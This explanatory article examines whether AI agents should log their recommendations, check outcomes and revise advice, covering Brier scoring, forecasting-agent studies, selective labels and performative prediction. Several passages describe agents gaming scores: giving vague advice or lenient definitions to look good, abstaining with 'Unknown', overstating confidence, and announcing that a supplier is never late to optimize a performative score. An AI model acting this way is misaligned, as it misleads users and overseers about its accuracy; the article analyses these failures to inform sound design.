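# Whether AI agents should track the outcomes of their recommendations and revise them

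## What it means for an AI agent to follow up on its advice

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal in steps. It reads instructions, uses tools such as a search engine or a company database, examines the results, and picks its next action. People also ask agents for advice, such as which supplier to use, which repair to try first, or how likely a project is to finish on time. A recommendation is an answer, forecast or piece of advice that someone may act on, and its outcome is what people observe in the world afterward. Follow-up means recording the advice, looking for and judging its outcome, and then revising the advice or telling someone about it.

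Suppose a buyer at a manufacturer asks an agent which of several firms should supply a part. The agent compares price lists, reads reviews and recommends supplier A, partly because supplier A promises quick delivery. The buyer places the order and closes the session. Weeks later, deliveries start arriving late and the assembly line stands idle.

An agent without follow-up does nothing at this point. No process reopens the old conversation, and the warehouse's receiving records never reach the model. If another buyer asks the same question the next day, the agent may well recommend supplier A again, for the same reasons. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, gives a similar example from programming, in which a debugging assistant with no memory retries on Monday the fix that broke the build on Friday.

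An agent that follows up on its advice could compare the receiving records with what it had told the buyer and judge whether the late deliveries were evidence against its recommendation. If they were, it could warn the buyer and withdraw the recommendation before the next order. It could also check delivery records more carefully the next time anyone asked about suppliers.

### The loop, step by step

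*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a system that interprets instructions, selects actions, observes outcomes and updates its internal state or memory. Within a task, this loop runs quickly. A search, for example, returns its results in seconds. The outcome of advice usually comes after the task is over, so following up requires steps that an ordinary agent doesn't need.

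The agent first has to keep a recommendation log, a dated record of what it advised, how confidently, on what grounds, and how someone could check the advice. Deciding what to record is hard because, as Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) notes, an agent must choose what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. On the day of the recommendation, supplier A's promise of quick delivery was one reason among several, and a summary of the session might easily omit it. Du warns that repeated summaries lose such details and recommends a separate store for the raw records.

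Next comes observing. Somebody has to look at the world again, whether the agent reads the receiving records on a schedule or the buyer comes back to complain. A formula in Du's survey helps to show why this step depends on the log. Du writes the updating of an agent's memory as

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

where $M_t$ is the memory at step $t$, $x_t$ the input, $a_t$ the action, $o_t$ the feedback from the environment, $r_t$ any reward-like signal, and $U$ the operation that writes the new memory. The formula pairs an action with the feedback of the same step. A late truck turns up many steps after the recommendation, as feedback on whatever the agent happens to be doing that day. Only an entry already in the memory can tie the truck back to supplier A.

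After observing an outcome, the agent still has to judge what it shows about the advice. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) notes that, within a single task, an agent may fail at step 15 because of a decision at step 3, and that the final result alone will not reveal which decision it was. The gap between decision and result is wider with advice. Supplier A may have delivered late because it planned badly, as some reviewers hinted, or because a storm closed a port, and Supplier B might have been even later.

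If the advice is judged to be poor, the agent can revise it and anything based on it, such as a production schedule that assumed prompt delivery. It can notify the people who acted on the advice. It can also learn, for example by saving to its memory a general rule (a lesson) to check a supplier's delivery record before comparing prices. An agent can take some of these steps without the others, and much of the argument about follow-up depends on which steps a person has in mind.

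### Where a change can land

Continual learning is learning that continues after a system is deployed. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* sorts such systems by where they keep new information: in the current session, in an external store that lasts across sessions, or in the model's parameters. A system can combine all three.

The mildest kind of learning is a change within the current conversation. If the buyer mentions a late delivery, the agent takes it into account for the next few answers, but the effect disappears when the session closes. This would not have helped in the supplier case, because the session had ended long before the first truck was late.

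Agent memory is text or data that an agent stores and reads again in later sessions, while the model itself stays the same. A person can open it, find the sentence about supplier A, and delete it. Developers want agents to have memory because it helps them complete tasks. Du reports that on MemoryArena, a test made of tasks that depend on one another across several sessions, an agent with active memory completed over 80% of tasks, while one that relied only on a long context completed roughly 45%. But a bad entry can mislead the agent for many steps, because what it reads affects what it does and therefore what it writes next. Memory also goes out of date if entries are only ever added. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, cites a test in which the facts changed partway through. An agent that kept adding to its memory scored 0.21, while an agent with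 no memory scored 0.31. The two results suggest that recording information helps only if a later step removes what is no longer true.

Weights are the numerical parameters set during training, and updating them changes the model itself. Nobody can simply delete a sentence about supplier A from the weights. A weight update also affects everyone who uses that version of the model, whereas an entry in a memory store affects only the agents that read the store. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, the usual practice is to keep weight updates separate from live use, so the model does not learn while people are talking to it. A company may collect feedback, train a new version on it, and evaluate that version before releasing it.

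### Keeping score, correcting and learning

"The agent should track how its advice turned out" can mean any of three proposals. One is to compare the agent's recommendations with their outcomes and publish the record, so that buyers know how far to trust it on suppliers. Another is to go back to the same buyer and correct the advice about that order. The third is to change how the agent advises the next buyer.

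An agent or the company running it can do one of these without the others. A company could keep a careful record of which recommendations succeeded and which failed, yet never contact its customers. An agent could warn the buyer about supplier A but keep choosing suppliers in the same way. It could also stop recommending supplier A to new buyers without telling the first buyer, who still has a contract with supplier A. An engineer might count that as a success because the agent improved, but the buyer probably wouldn't.

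The proposals also carry different risks. A score that only people read does not change the agent. A correction affects people and their plans, and it can also be wrong or arrive too late to help. Changing future behavior alters the agent, and most safety concerns are about this.

### Why it might make agents better or worse

An AI system is aligned to the extent that it pursues what its developers and users intend, within the limits they set, even when nobody is checking. Misalignment ranges from small bad habits to a durable objective incompatible with human safety or control. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes this extreme, which current studies have not demonstrated in deployed frontier models.

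Following up on advice might correct a weakness in how models are trained. Developers train them partly on people's ratings, and people usually rate an answer when they read it. At that point, a pleasing answer can be hard to tell from a true one. Outcomes, such as late deliveries, don't depend on how agreeable the advice was. If agents were judged by outcomes, errors that now go unnoticed after a session ends would be found, and agents would be rewarded for accuracy more than for pleasing people. An honest track record would also help people decide when to overrule the agent.

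An agent can learn the wrong lesson from its results, though. In a customer-service scenario from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), the agent's memory shows that refunds "succeeded" 99.5% of the time and explanations of policy 2% of the time, where success means a high satisfaction score. When a customer asks what the exchange policy is, the agent cites the 99.5% to justify its action. Even if both figures are accurate, they are a poor guide to whether the agent should give a refund, because customers like getting money.

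The agent may also have a stake in the result. If deliveries count toward the purchasing agent's score, it gains from anything that makes the score look good, including advice too vague to be proven wrong and a lenient definition of "late". This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. CSIS notes that models in experiments sometimes learn to do this.

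Critics also worry that safety tests will go out of date. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that when a government institute tests a model for dangerous capabilities, it tests a fixed object, and the result stays valid until the next update. An agent that learns on the job keeps changing after the test. Current methods are too expensive to run continually, according to the slides of the *CoLLAS 2025 keynote* (2025), from a research conference on lifelong learning. Keeping the weights fixed doesn't settle the matter either. The essay *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* argues that a model with lasting memory will accumulate new beliefs and behaviors, and that its effective alignment may change with them, which other writers discuss as drift. The essay also predicts that developers will add memory anyway, because a worker who cannot learn anything new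 is hard to employ.

These worries apply more to some parts of follow-up than to others. Someone could accept all of them and still want the recommendation log and the call to the buyer, because neither requires the agent to change. The hoped-for benefits also depend on different parts. Exposing errors requires only a score and someone to read it, but rewarding truth over flattery requires the outcomes to reach the agent's memory or training, which is where the dangers arise.

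### The parts that already exist as products

Anthropic's hosted service for agents, Claude Managed Agents, offers memory that lasts across sessions, which covers part of the recording step. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, one customer describes document-checking agents that use this memory to identify and remember common problems, and credits the memory with making verification 30% faster.

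The company went further at a developer conference on May 6, 2026, when it introduced "dreaming," a scheduled job that reviews an agent's past sessions and edits its memory. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported the news the same day. According to *Dreams*, Anthropic's guide for developers, a Claude model reads an existing memory store and between 1 and 100 transcripts of past sessions. It looks for patterns, merges duplicate entries, replaces stale or contradicted entries with the latest value, and writes the result to a new store. Dreaming leaves the old store unchanged, so developers can discard the new one if they dislike it. According to Anthropic's launch post, *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), developers can let dreaming update memory automatically or review the changes first. Dreaming was still a research preview in November 2026.

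Dreaming therefore covers part of the revising and learning in the loop, but it can draw only on the transcripts and the old store. If a later session included the receiving records, or a buyer complained about supplier A in one, dreaming could change the entry. If nobody brought the late deliveries into a session, the entry would stay favorable. The gains that Anthropic reports are consistent with this limit. Harvey, a company that makes software for lawyers, saw its agents' completion rates rise about sixfold in tests with dreaming, and the lessons it mentions are workarounds for file types and patterns in the use of tools. An agent can learn these during a session, but it doesn't find out there whether a piece of legal work held up in court.

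The name of Anthropic's "outcomes" feature could mislead, because the feature checks an agent's work during a session and doesn't track what happens after someone uses it. A developer writes a rubric, a list of criteria for the finished work. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* explains that a separate grader, which does not share the working agent's context, checks the work against each criterion and explains what passed and what failed. The agent then revises and resubmits the work, for three rounds by default and twenty at most. Once the work meets the criteria, the session goes idle. In Anthropic's tests, the feature raised task success by up to 10 points over a standard prompting loop.

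Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, describe how the grader checked a research brief about the economics of fast charging for electric cars. It opened every cited page and searched for every quotation. It rejected the first draft, which gave no figure for one type of electricity cost and relied on a news article for a company's losses. It rejected the second because the new source for those losses was a press release filed with the regulator, when the rubric required the company's annual or quarterly report. The third draft passed, about thirteen minutes after the start. This careful checking surely improved the brief, but it covered only the document. An investor who built a charging station based on the brief would find out over the following years whether the break-even figure was accurate, but the feature would not track that result.

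The sample rubric in Anthropic's guide, written for a financial model of a company, requires revenue projections for at least five years ahead, with growth assumptions that are stated and reasonable. The grader can confirm within minutes that the projections are there, but following up on them would mean comparing them with the company's actual revenue over those years. A developer who wanted the agent to do that would have to arrange it separately.

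Some research systems feed later results back into advice. In *DriveDreamer-RSI* (2026), an agent constructs training data for the perception software of self-driving cars and keeps a memory of which methods worked. After each round, a language model reviews that memory against the new results. It adjusts recommendations when outcomes differ and retires advice that later evidence has superseded. The revised entries keep their supporting records and can link to the entries they replace. The system has a large advantage over the purchasing agent because each result comes back attached to the method that produced it, whereas late deliveries reach a warehouse with no record of who recommended the supplier or why.

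## Recording advice so that it can be checked and scored

If the only record of the agent's advice is "supplier A is a reliable choice", the buyer can't tell months after the order whether the advice was good. A delivery record can't confirm the advice, because no record could prove it wrong. Even if half the deliveries came late, someone defending the agent could answer that the parts were sound, that a few days hardly count, or that "reliable" never referred to dates.

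*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines the claims that companies make about their own agents. By its definition, an outsider can audit such a claim only if it specifies, before any verdict, the policy to judge by, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule that turns those records into a verdict. "Our agent is safe" can't be audited because it specifies none of these. An auditable claim can turn out to be supported, contradicted or, when a needed record is missing, undecidable. Advice needs the same details, recorded on the day it is given. Once trucks have started arriving late, for example, the agent's maker and the buyer will each prefer the definition of "late" that suits them.

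### What an entry contains

An entry in the recommendation log for the supplier case might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Order the part from supplier A |
| Claim | Each delivery reaches the dock by the date on the purchase order |
| Probability | 80% for each delivery, on evidence worth about ten past deliveries |
| Date | Day of the advice, with the version of the agent that gave it |
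| Deciding rule | The warehouse's receiving record settles it; an incomplete shipment counts as late; review after ten deliveries |
| Rejected alternative | Supplier B, 70% on time, at a similar price |
| Evidence | Copies of the price lists, the reviews and A's delivery promise |

The recommendation "Order from supplier A" combines forecasts with a judgment about how much on-time delivery is worth. Only the forecasts can turn out true or false, so the log has to list them separately. A poor forecast score doesn't show that the choice was bad, since a buyer with a full warehouse might sensibly accept late parts at a low price.

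The rule for deciding whether a prediction came true needs the most care. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) ask forecasting agents whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The statistics office's August 13 release settles the answer. If the question didn't specify first estimates, a later revision of either figure could reopen it.

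It also matters who writes the record used to check a claim. In an invented case from Zhao, a firm states that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. For one email, the agent's own log holds a confirmation from the chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no approval on file, which contradicts the firm's claim. An auditor with only the agent's log might well have accepted the claim. By the same reasoning, the warehouse, not the agent, should record when the truck arrived. Nobody can tell from a log alone that an entry was never written. To catch an agent that logs only its safer recommendations, somebody has to compare the log with a separate record, such as the platform's transcripts of the agent's sessions.

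The evidence field should hold copies of web pages, not just links, because pages change. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on forecasting the news day by day, describes a page that a search engine dated to January 9, 2026, even though it listed the medallists of an Olympic ski race held on February 8. Anyone judging old advice from live links would face the same problem and might blame an agent for missing something nobody had yet published.

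Rejected alternatives are easy to leave out because they have no outcomes to record. *Brain API* (2026), which describes a control system for agents, compares two kinds of record on six questions that an auditor might ask after a decision. It reports that all six could be answered from a record listing the options considered and the reasons for each rejection, but only two from an ordinary log of one proposal and one verdict. The ordinary log could not have answered two of the questions, because they concern alternatives it never receives. But a buyer would ask those questions too. If A disappoints, the obvious next step is to look at B, and without the entry the agent would have to reconstruct why it rejected B.

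### How the Brier score works

One late delivery contradicts the claim that A is always on time. It doesn't contradict a claim of 80%, which allows for one late delivery in five. Probabilities therefore need a score that accumulates over many results, and the usual one is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

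Here $p_i$ is the forecast probability of event $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The score rewards honesty, which takes a line of algebra to see. Suppose the agent believes that the chance of an on-time delivery is $q$ but reports $p$. By its own lights, it should expect a score of

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

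The second term on the right doesn't depend on the report. The first is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise, so the agent does best by reporting what it believes. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Many natural-looking scores lack it. If the penalty were the absolute difference between $p$ and the result, an agent that believed 80% would expect a penalty of 0.32 for saying so and only 0.20 for claiming certainty. The algebra assumes that $q$ doesn't depend on the report, which is false when a forecast changes its own result.

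A related measure is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. As *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, points out, a forecast of 0.7 is calibrated only in aggregate: about 30% of the events given that number should fail to happen. The common summary is the expected calibration error, which sorts forecasts into bins by probability and averages the gap in each:

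$$ECE = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b|$$

Bin $b$ holds $n_b$ forecasts, with mean probability $\bar{p}_b$ and observed frequency $\bar{y}_b$. A well-calibrated agent can still give useless advice. For example, an agent that forecast the industry's average on-time rate for every supplier would be perfectly calibrated across the industry but couldn't help anyone choose between suppliers. The Brier score penalizes this agent for never moving its forecasts closer to 0 or 1 when the evidence would justify it.

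### Ten deliveries from supplier A

Suppose five of A's first ten deliveries arrive on time. The agent scores $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ on each of these and $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$ on each late one. The average is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. If the true chance of an on-time delivery had been 80%, the expected score would have been $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$.

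Bad luck could explain the gap. If each delivery had an independent 80% chance of being on time, five or fewer of ten would be on time about 3% of the time. That is decent evidence against the agent's number. But if an agent correctly rated a hundred suppliers at 80%, about three would still have records this poor, and someone who reviews only the suppliers that drew complaints will see those three. It is also doubtful that the deliveries are independent. One closed port could delay five shipments at once, and the five late deliveries would then be closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

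To advise the buyer on whether to switch to B, the agent has to combine its first estimate with the new results. A beta distribution is a convenient way to record an estimate and its weight. Beta(8,2) has a mean of 8/10 and carries the weight of ten deliveries, eight of them on time. Each new on-time delivery adds one to the first number, and each late one adds one to the second. If the first new delivery is late, the estimate drops from 0.80 to 8/11, or 0.73. After all ten results, it is 13/20, or 0.65.

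B's figure in the log is 0.70, so A is still the better choice after one late truck, and an agent that switched to B at that point would be overreacting. The full record justifies switching, provided that price and quality are about equal and nothing has changed at B.

These conclusions depend on how much evidence the original 80% represented, which is why the entry records it. If the agent had based the number on the equivalent of five deliveries, Beta(4,1), one late delivery would have lowered A to 0.67 and put B ahead immediately. If it had used the equivalent of a hundred, A would still have been at 0.77 after all ten results. An agent that logged only "80%" could later justify either keeping A or switching to B.

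### What forecasting agents show about updating

Forecasting agents provide the cleanest test of whether a language model can use such a record, because their questions resolve publicly and their answers rarely affect the events they predict. Researchers have built several environments that replay past news to a model trained before the events. The scores below can be compared only within a study, because some researchers sum the squared errors over every possible answer, which gives larger numbers than the yes-or-no formula above.

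In FutureSim, an agent gets 330 questions about the first three months of 2026, such as who will become Nepal's prime minister. Each simulated day, it can search the news so far, revise its forecasts and keep notes. When a question resolves, it sees the answer and its score. The best agent, built on GPT 5.5, ranked the right answer first on 25% of the questions, and several others scored worse than they would have by making no forecasts. Notes helped, since all three models that Goel and colleagues tested without memory did worse. But the notes mixed feedback on resolved questions with evidence and old reasoning, so the gain doesn't show how much seeing outcomes helped.

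The agents updated less than they should have. When Goel and colleagues started every agent from the weakest agent's forecasts, none recovered even to the score for making no forecasts, although they kept receiving their poor results. GPT 5.5 reached 24.8% accuracy by revising its forecasts over the simulated months, but 31.2% when it answered each question from scratch one day before the question resolved. Its probability score barely differed, so the fresh start helped it pick the right answer more than it helped it judge its own confidence. With the news frozen at the first day, accuracy was only 17.9%, and the agent's revisions mostly made it more confident without new evidence. Some agents also came to treat their own notes as established fact. This is a serious risk for follow-up, because an agent that reads its earlier reasons for choosing A before looking at the delivery record may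 find those reasons convincing again.

In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a tighter comparison of forecasting with and without earlier notes. They gave 12 models 230 events from Polymarket, a site where people bet on real-world events, and had each model forecast every event on several fixed dates. In one condition, the model started each date with only the question and its search tools. In the other, it also received a notebook with its previous assessment, the evidence for it and the open questions. The environment never revealed outcomes, so the notebook contained only research.

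The notebook improved the Brier score for six models and worsened it for the other six. Its clear benefit was cost, which fell by a median of 24% for the five proprietary models, apparently because they didn't repeat old searches. The models responded to news. Without the notebook, their average Brier score improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third, and it improved about ten times as much between dates with plenty of new evidence as between dates with little. The betting market's score improved from 0.597 to 0.438 over the same period. Bettors may have had sources outside the news archive, but the models still seem to have revised their forecasts too little.

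*ForecastCompass* (Chang, Du and colleagues, 2026) sets out to test lessons drawn from outcomes alone, which neither of the previous designs does. Its agent keeps a memory organized by type of question. Each week, after a batch of questions resolves, a model reviews them using later evidence and compares that review with the original reasoning. It then revises the memory's guidance on which factors to check and how confident to be. Only resolved questions can change the memory, and the agent uses the revised memory only on later questions.

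With GPT-5-mini, the average Brier score improved from 0.150 to 0.075 on one set of questions and from 0.241 to 0.187 on another. Most of that improvement came from the first version of the memory, as a copy that never received the weekly revisions scored 0.083 and 0.203. The revisions mattered more for Gemini 2.5 Flash, accounting for about half of the improvement on the second set. Chang and colleagues attribute the method's success to pooling many cases, since one resolved question doesn't show which factor the agent misjudged. A rival method that wrote a lesson after each outcome left GPT-5-mini's score at 0.150 on the first set.

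Newer models still have trouble weighing new evidence. Wang and colleagues tested agents built on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and six other models on questions posed as of July 1, 2026. With search, the best agents did as well as the market on the 54 questions that had a market price. On about a quarter of all questions, the agents did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%. One recurring error was trusting unofficial reports over newer official statements, which in the purchasing case would mean believing the reviews over the warehouse.

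### Training on resolved forecasts

The methods so far leave the model's weights unchanged, but developers can also train a model on resolved forecasts through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the better-scoring ones. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 resolved events. The model searched the news and forecast each event on several dates, and the outcome determined each forecast's Brier score. On 230 later events, the model's Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 and its accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%.

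To find out what the model had learned, the researchers varied which articles each model read. Other models forecast slightly better, by 0.011 to 0.016, from the articles the trained model had found than from those the untrained version had found. When both versions read the same articles, the trained one beat the untrained one by about 0.06. So most of the gain came from turning evidence into probabilities more accurately, and some came from better searching. Training on forecasts from several dates per event also helped. A version trained on one forecast per event reached only 0.668, and the advantage of several dates was greatest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. Carrying a notebook from one date to the next did not help here either.

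A proper score doesn't guarantee honest probabilities once it becomes a training signal. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, compares each attempt with the average of its group and then, in the standard version, divides by the group's standard deviation. Ye and colleagues prove that, for large groups, this division shifts the target from the true probability $q(k)$ of outcome $k$ to

$$\tilde{q}(k) \propto \frac{q(k)}{\sigma_k + \epsilon}$$

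where $\sigma_k$ is the spread of the scores when $k$ happens and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Take a model whose forecasts cluster around a correct 80%. Small differences between those forecasts change the score four times as much after a late delivery as after a punctual one, so late deliveries lose most of their influence, and the formula gives a new target of about 94%. In the experiments, the standard version did make the model overconfident while leaving its accuracy about the same. Leaving out the division removes this distortion. Someone who checked only how often the model's first choice was right would have missed the fault.

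The choice of proper score also matters. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on 7,076 resolved questions using five different proper scores. Training on the Brier score lowered that score from 0.186 to 0.165 and calibration error from 0.110 to 0.057. Training on a logarithmic score instead lowered calibration error to 0.043. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), the model had to name the answer itself, and when it was rewarded on the Brier score alone, it replied "Unknown" in about 40% of samples. Adding a reward for correct answers reduced this to about 4%. An adviser scored only on its errors could also avoid them by not answering, so the log should count the questions it declined.

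Single outcomes are also noisy training signals. The right forecast for rolling a six is one in six, yet on any particular roll a forecast of 0 or 1 scores best. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, imitated this noise by replacing the answers to arithmetic problems with weighted coin flips. In one run the model learned almost as well as from the true answers, and in another it learned little more than the required format. Levy got better results by training on market prices instead of outcomes. The later successes used more questions, which gives luck more chance to average out, but few buyers will supply thousands of resolved orders.

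### How much carries over to ordinary advice

By the summer of 2026, the best AI systems had probably caught up with elite human forecasters on one standard benchmark, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that many of the benchmark's questions can be settled from sports databases or climate records, unlike the problems decision-makers bring to Good Judgment's forecasters, which often come with little data. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in making this objection, but the objection is a reasonable one for advice generally.

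Benchmark designers choose questions that can be settled later, and they discard a lot of material to find them. Goel and colleagues started with more than 10,000 news articles and ended with 330 questions. Turtel and colleagues exclude any question without an unambiguous answer. An adviser can't be so selective, because people ask which candidate to hire or whether to move the factory, and most of what they care about has no agreed date or record for judging it. The log can still include the parts that can be checked, such as whether the new hire is still there after a year, as long as nobody mistakes a score on those parts for a score on the whole recommendation.

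Delay is a problem even for clear questions. A buyer who orders monthly needs ten months to collect ten deliveries, and by then the agent may run on a different model. Pooling all the agent's 80% forecasts, about suppliers, repairs and deadlines, helps somewhat because it can test the agent's calibration long before any one supplier has a useful record. It won't show whether 80% is accurate for supplier A.

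The worst gap arises when some outcomes are more likely to be reported than others. Suppose a hundred buyers each take one delivery from A, which is on time 80% of the time. Half of the twenty disappointed buyers complain, but only one in twenty of the satisfied buyers reports back. The agent then hears of ten late deliveries and four punctual ones, and if it calculates A's on-time rate from these reports alone, it gets 29%. Collecting more reports this way only makes the wrong figure look more reliable. The log has to show the other 86 deliveries as unknown. Where it can, the agent should take outcomes from a record that someone keeps regardless of the result, such as the one a warehouse keeps of every truck.

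## What a later outcome does and does not show about the advice

Even a complete log of supplier A's ten deliveries, five of them late, can't show whether the buyer should have ordered from someone else, because that depends on how other suppliers would have delivered the same orders.

### The deliveries supplier B never made

A counterfactual is what would have happened if the agent had given different advice or the buyer had ignored it. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a paper on algorithms that support human decisions, points out that people observe the outcome of only one of the possible decisions. The buyer ordered from A, so the receiving record lists A's trucks and none of B's.

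Better estimates of the suppliers' on-time rates would still not show whether the advice caused a particular late delivery. Suppose the agent learns that the true rates for this buyer's orders are 50% for A and 70% for B. Choosing A then means an average of 20 fewer on-time deliveries per hundred orders, but the rates don't show which of A's late orders B would have delivered on time. If the two suppliers use the same port and tend to be late in the same weeks, B would have been late with many of the same orders. If their bad weeks never coincide, B would have been on time whenever A was late.

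The two rates imply only that A would be late and B on time on between 20% (0.5 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.2) and 50% of orders. Since A is late on half of all orders, B would have been on time for between 40% and 100% of A's late deliveries. Data from more deliveries wouldn't narrow this range, because each order goes to one supplier, but details about the week in question can, such as a notice that the port was closed to everyone. An agent can therefore often justify saying that B would have been better on average, but seldom that B's truck would have come on time that Tuesday.

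### Results exist only for advice that someone followed

A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer sees how a candidate performs only after hiring them. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) uses both examples to introduce the selective labels problem, in which someone's earlier decision determines whether there is a label, meaning a recorded result for a model to learn from.

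The people who receive advice decide whether to follow it. Suppose the agent recommends supplier A to 100 buyers. Sixty follow the advice, and forty decline because they have heard that A has trouble delivering to their region. A delivers on time to 85% of the sixty and would have delivered on time to 50% of the forty. The log shows an on-time rate of 85%, but the rate would have been 71% if all 100 buyers had followed the advice.

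*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) expresses the difference in symbols. The agent needs to estimate $P(Y=1 \mid X)$, the chance of a good result $Y$ in a case with recorded features $X$. Its data come only from cases where a person had already decided to go ahead ($D=1$), so they give $P(Y=1 \mid X, D=1)$ instead. If that person knew something that isn't in $X$, as the forty buyers did, the two probabilities can differ greatly.

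Experience of this kind can also sustain false confidence. In a 1978 article in *Psychological Review*, Einhorn and Hogarth asked why people remain so sure of judgments that research had repeatedly found to be poor. They attributed this confidence to how often people receive positive and negative feedback, how much each kind matters to them, and how hard they find it to look for evidence against their own beliefs.

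Suppose an agent screens 100 suppliers, 70 of which would perform well, and approves 20. If it chose at random, it could expect 14 of the 20 to perform well, a success rate of 70%. It would never find out that it had also rejected about 56 good suppliers.

In 1979 the Texas legislature made the University of Texas Medical School at Houston admit 50 more students, all of whom the school had already rejected, largely because of impressions from interviews. *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* reports that these students and those the school had first accepted did not differ meaningfully in dropout or in academic or clinical performance by the end of medical training and one further year. Without the law, the school would have seen only that the students it preferred became competent doctors, and it might well have credited the interviews.

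### Advice that changes its own result

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank estimates that an applicant has a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself less accurate. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues note in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) that a navigation system can send so many drivers down the fastest route that the route stops being the fastest.

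To see what this does to a track record, suppose many buyers read the figure that the agent publishes for supplier A. A high figure brings A steady orders, which pay for a second shift and more trucks. Let A's true on-time rate, when the agent announces $q$, be

$$r(q) = 0.3 + 0.5q$$

If the agent announces 80%, supplier A delivers 70% on time. The agent refits its estimate to the new data and announces 70%, and A delivers 65%. It then announces 65%, and A delivers 62.5%. Each round halves the distance to 60%, the only forecast that matches the delivery rate it produces. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, because fitting the model again would change nothing. At 60% the forecast looks perfectly calibrated, but 60% isn't a fixed property of A, which would have delivered 45% on time if the agent had kept announcing 30%.

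Now suppose the agent picks its announcement to get the best Brier score. The earlier proof that honesty gets the best score assumed that the true chance doesn't depend on the report. Here it does, and the expected score becomes

$$(q - r(q))^2 + r(q)\,(1 - r(q)) = 0.3 - 0.1q$$

which keeps improving until $q = 1$.

| Announced rate | True rate | Penalty for misstatement | Penalty from chance | Expected Brier score |
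|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 0.2475 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

By stating 100%, the agent overstates the true rate by 20 points, which worsens its score by 0.04. But its score also improves by 0.08, because a supplier that is punctual 80% of the time is easier to predict than one that is punctual 60% of the time. An agent that optimized its score would therefore tell buyers that A is never late, even though one truck in five would be late.

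Deliveries improve in this example, but the score improves whenever results become more predictable, even if that means more late deliveries. If the rule were $0.2 + 0.5q$, the stable figure would be 40% and the best-scoring announcement would be 0%, at which A would deliver only 20% on time. The incentive to announce something other than the stable figure shrinks as the agent's influence shrinks. Under the rule $0.45 + 0.25q$, the stable figure is again 60%, and the best-scoring announcement is 65%, with a true rate of about 61%.

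Replacing the Brier score with another proper score doesn't remove the difficulty. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring assumes the forecast has no effect on the event, an assumption McCarthy stated in 1956. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues drop this assumption in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) and prove that, for every strictly proper score, there are situations in which the only accurate forecast does not get the best expected score. This mismatch is the normal case under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds to the forecast.

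For yes-or-no questions, a score can be designed to keep the report with the best expected score as close to the truth as one likes, provided the forecast's influence on the outcome has a known limit. Such a score penalizes errors in one part of the probability range vastly more than errors in another. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can guarantee arbitrarily accurate reports. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) uses a model with audits and constructs a class of scores for yes-or-no forecasts that discourages manipulation.

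The accuracy of a forecast also depends on how the agent learns. Oesterheld and colleagues show that learning methods lead to accurate forecasts if they treat the world's response as fixed while adjusting the forecast, as refitting does. The overstatement arises when the agent chooses a forecast partly for its effect on the outcome.

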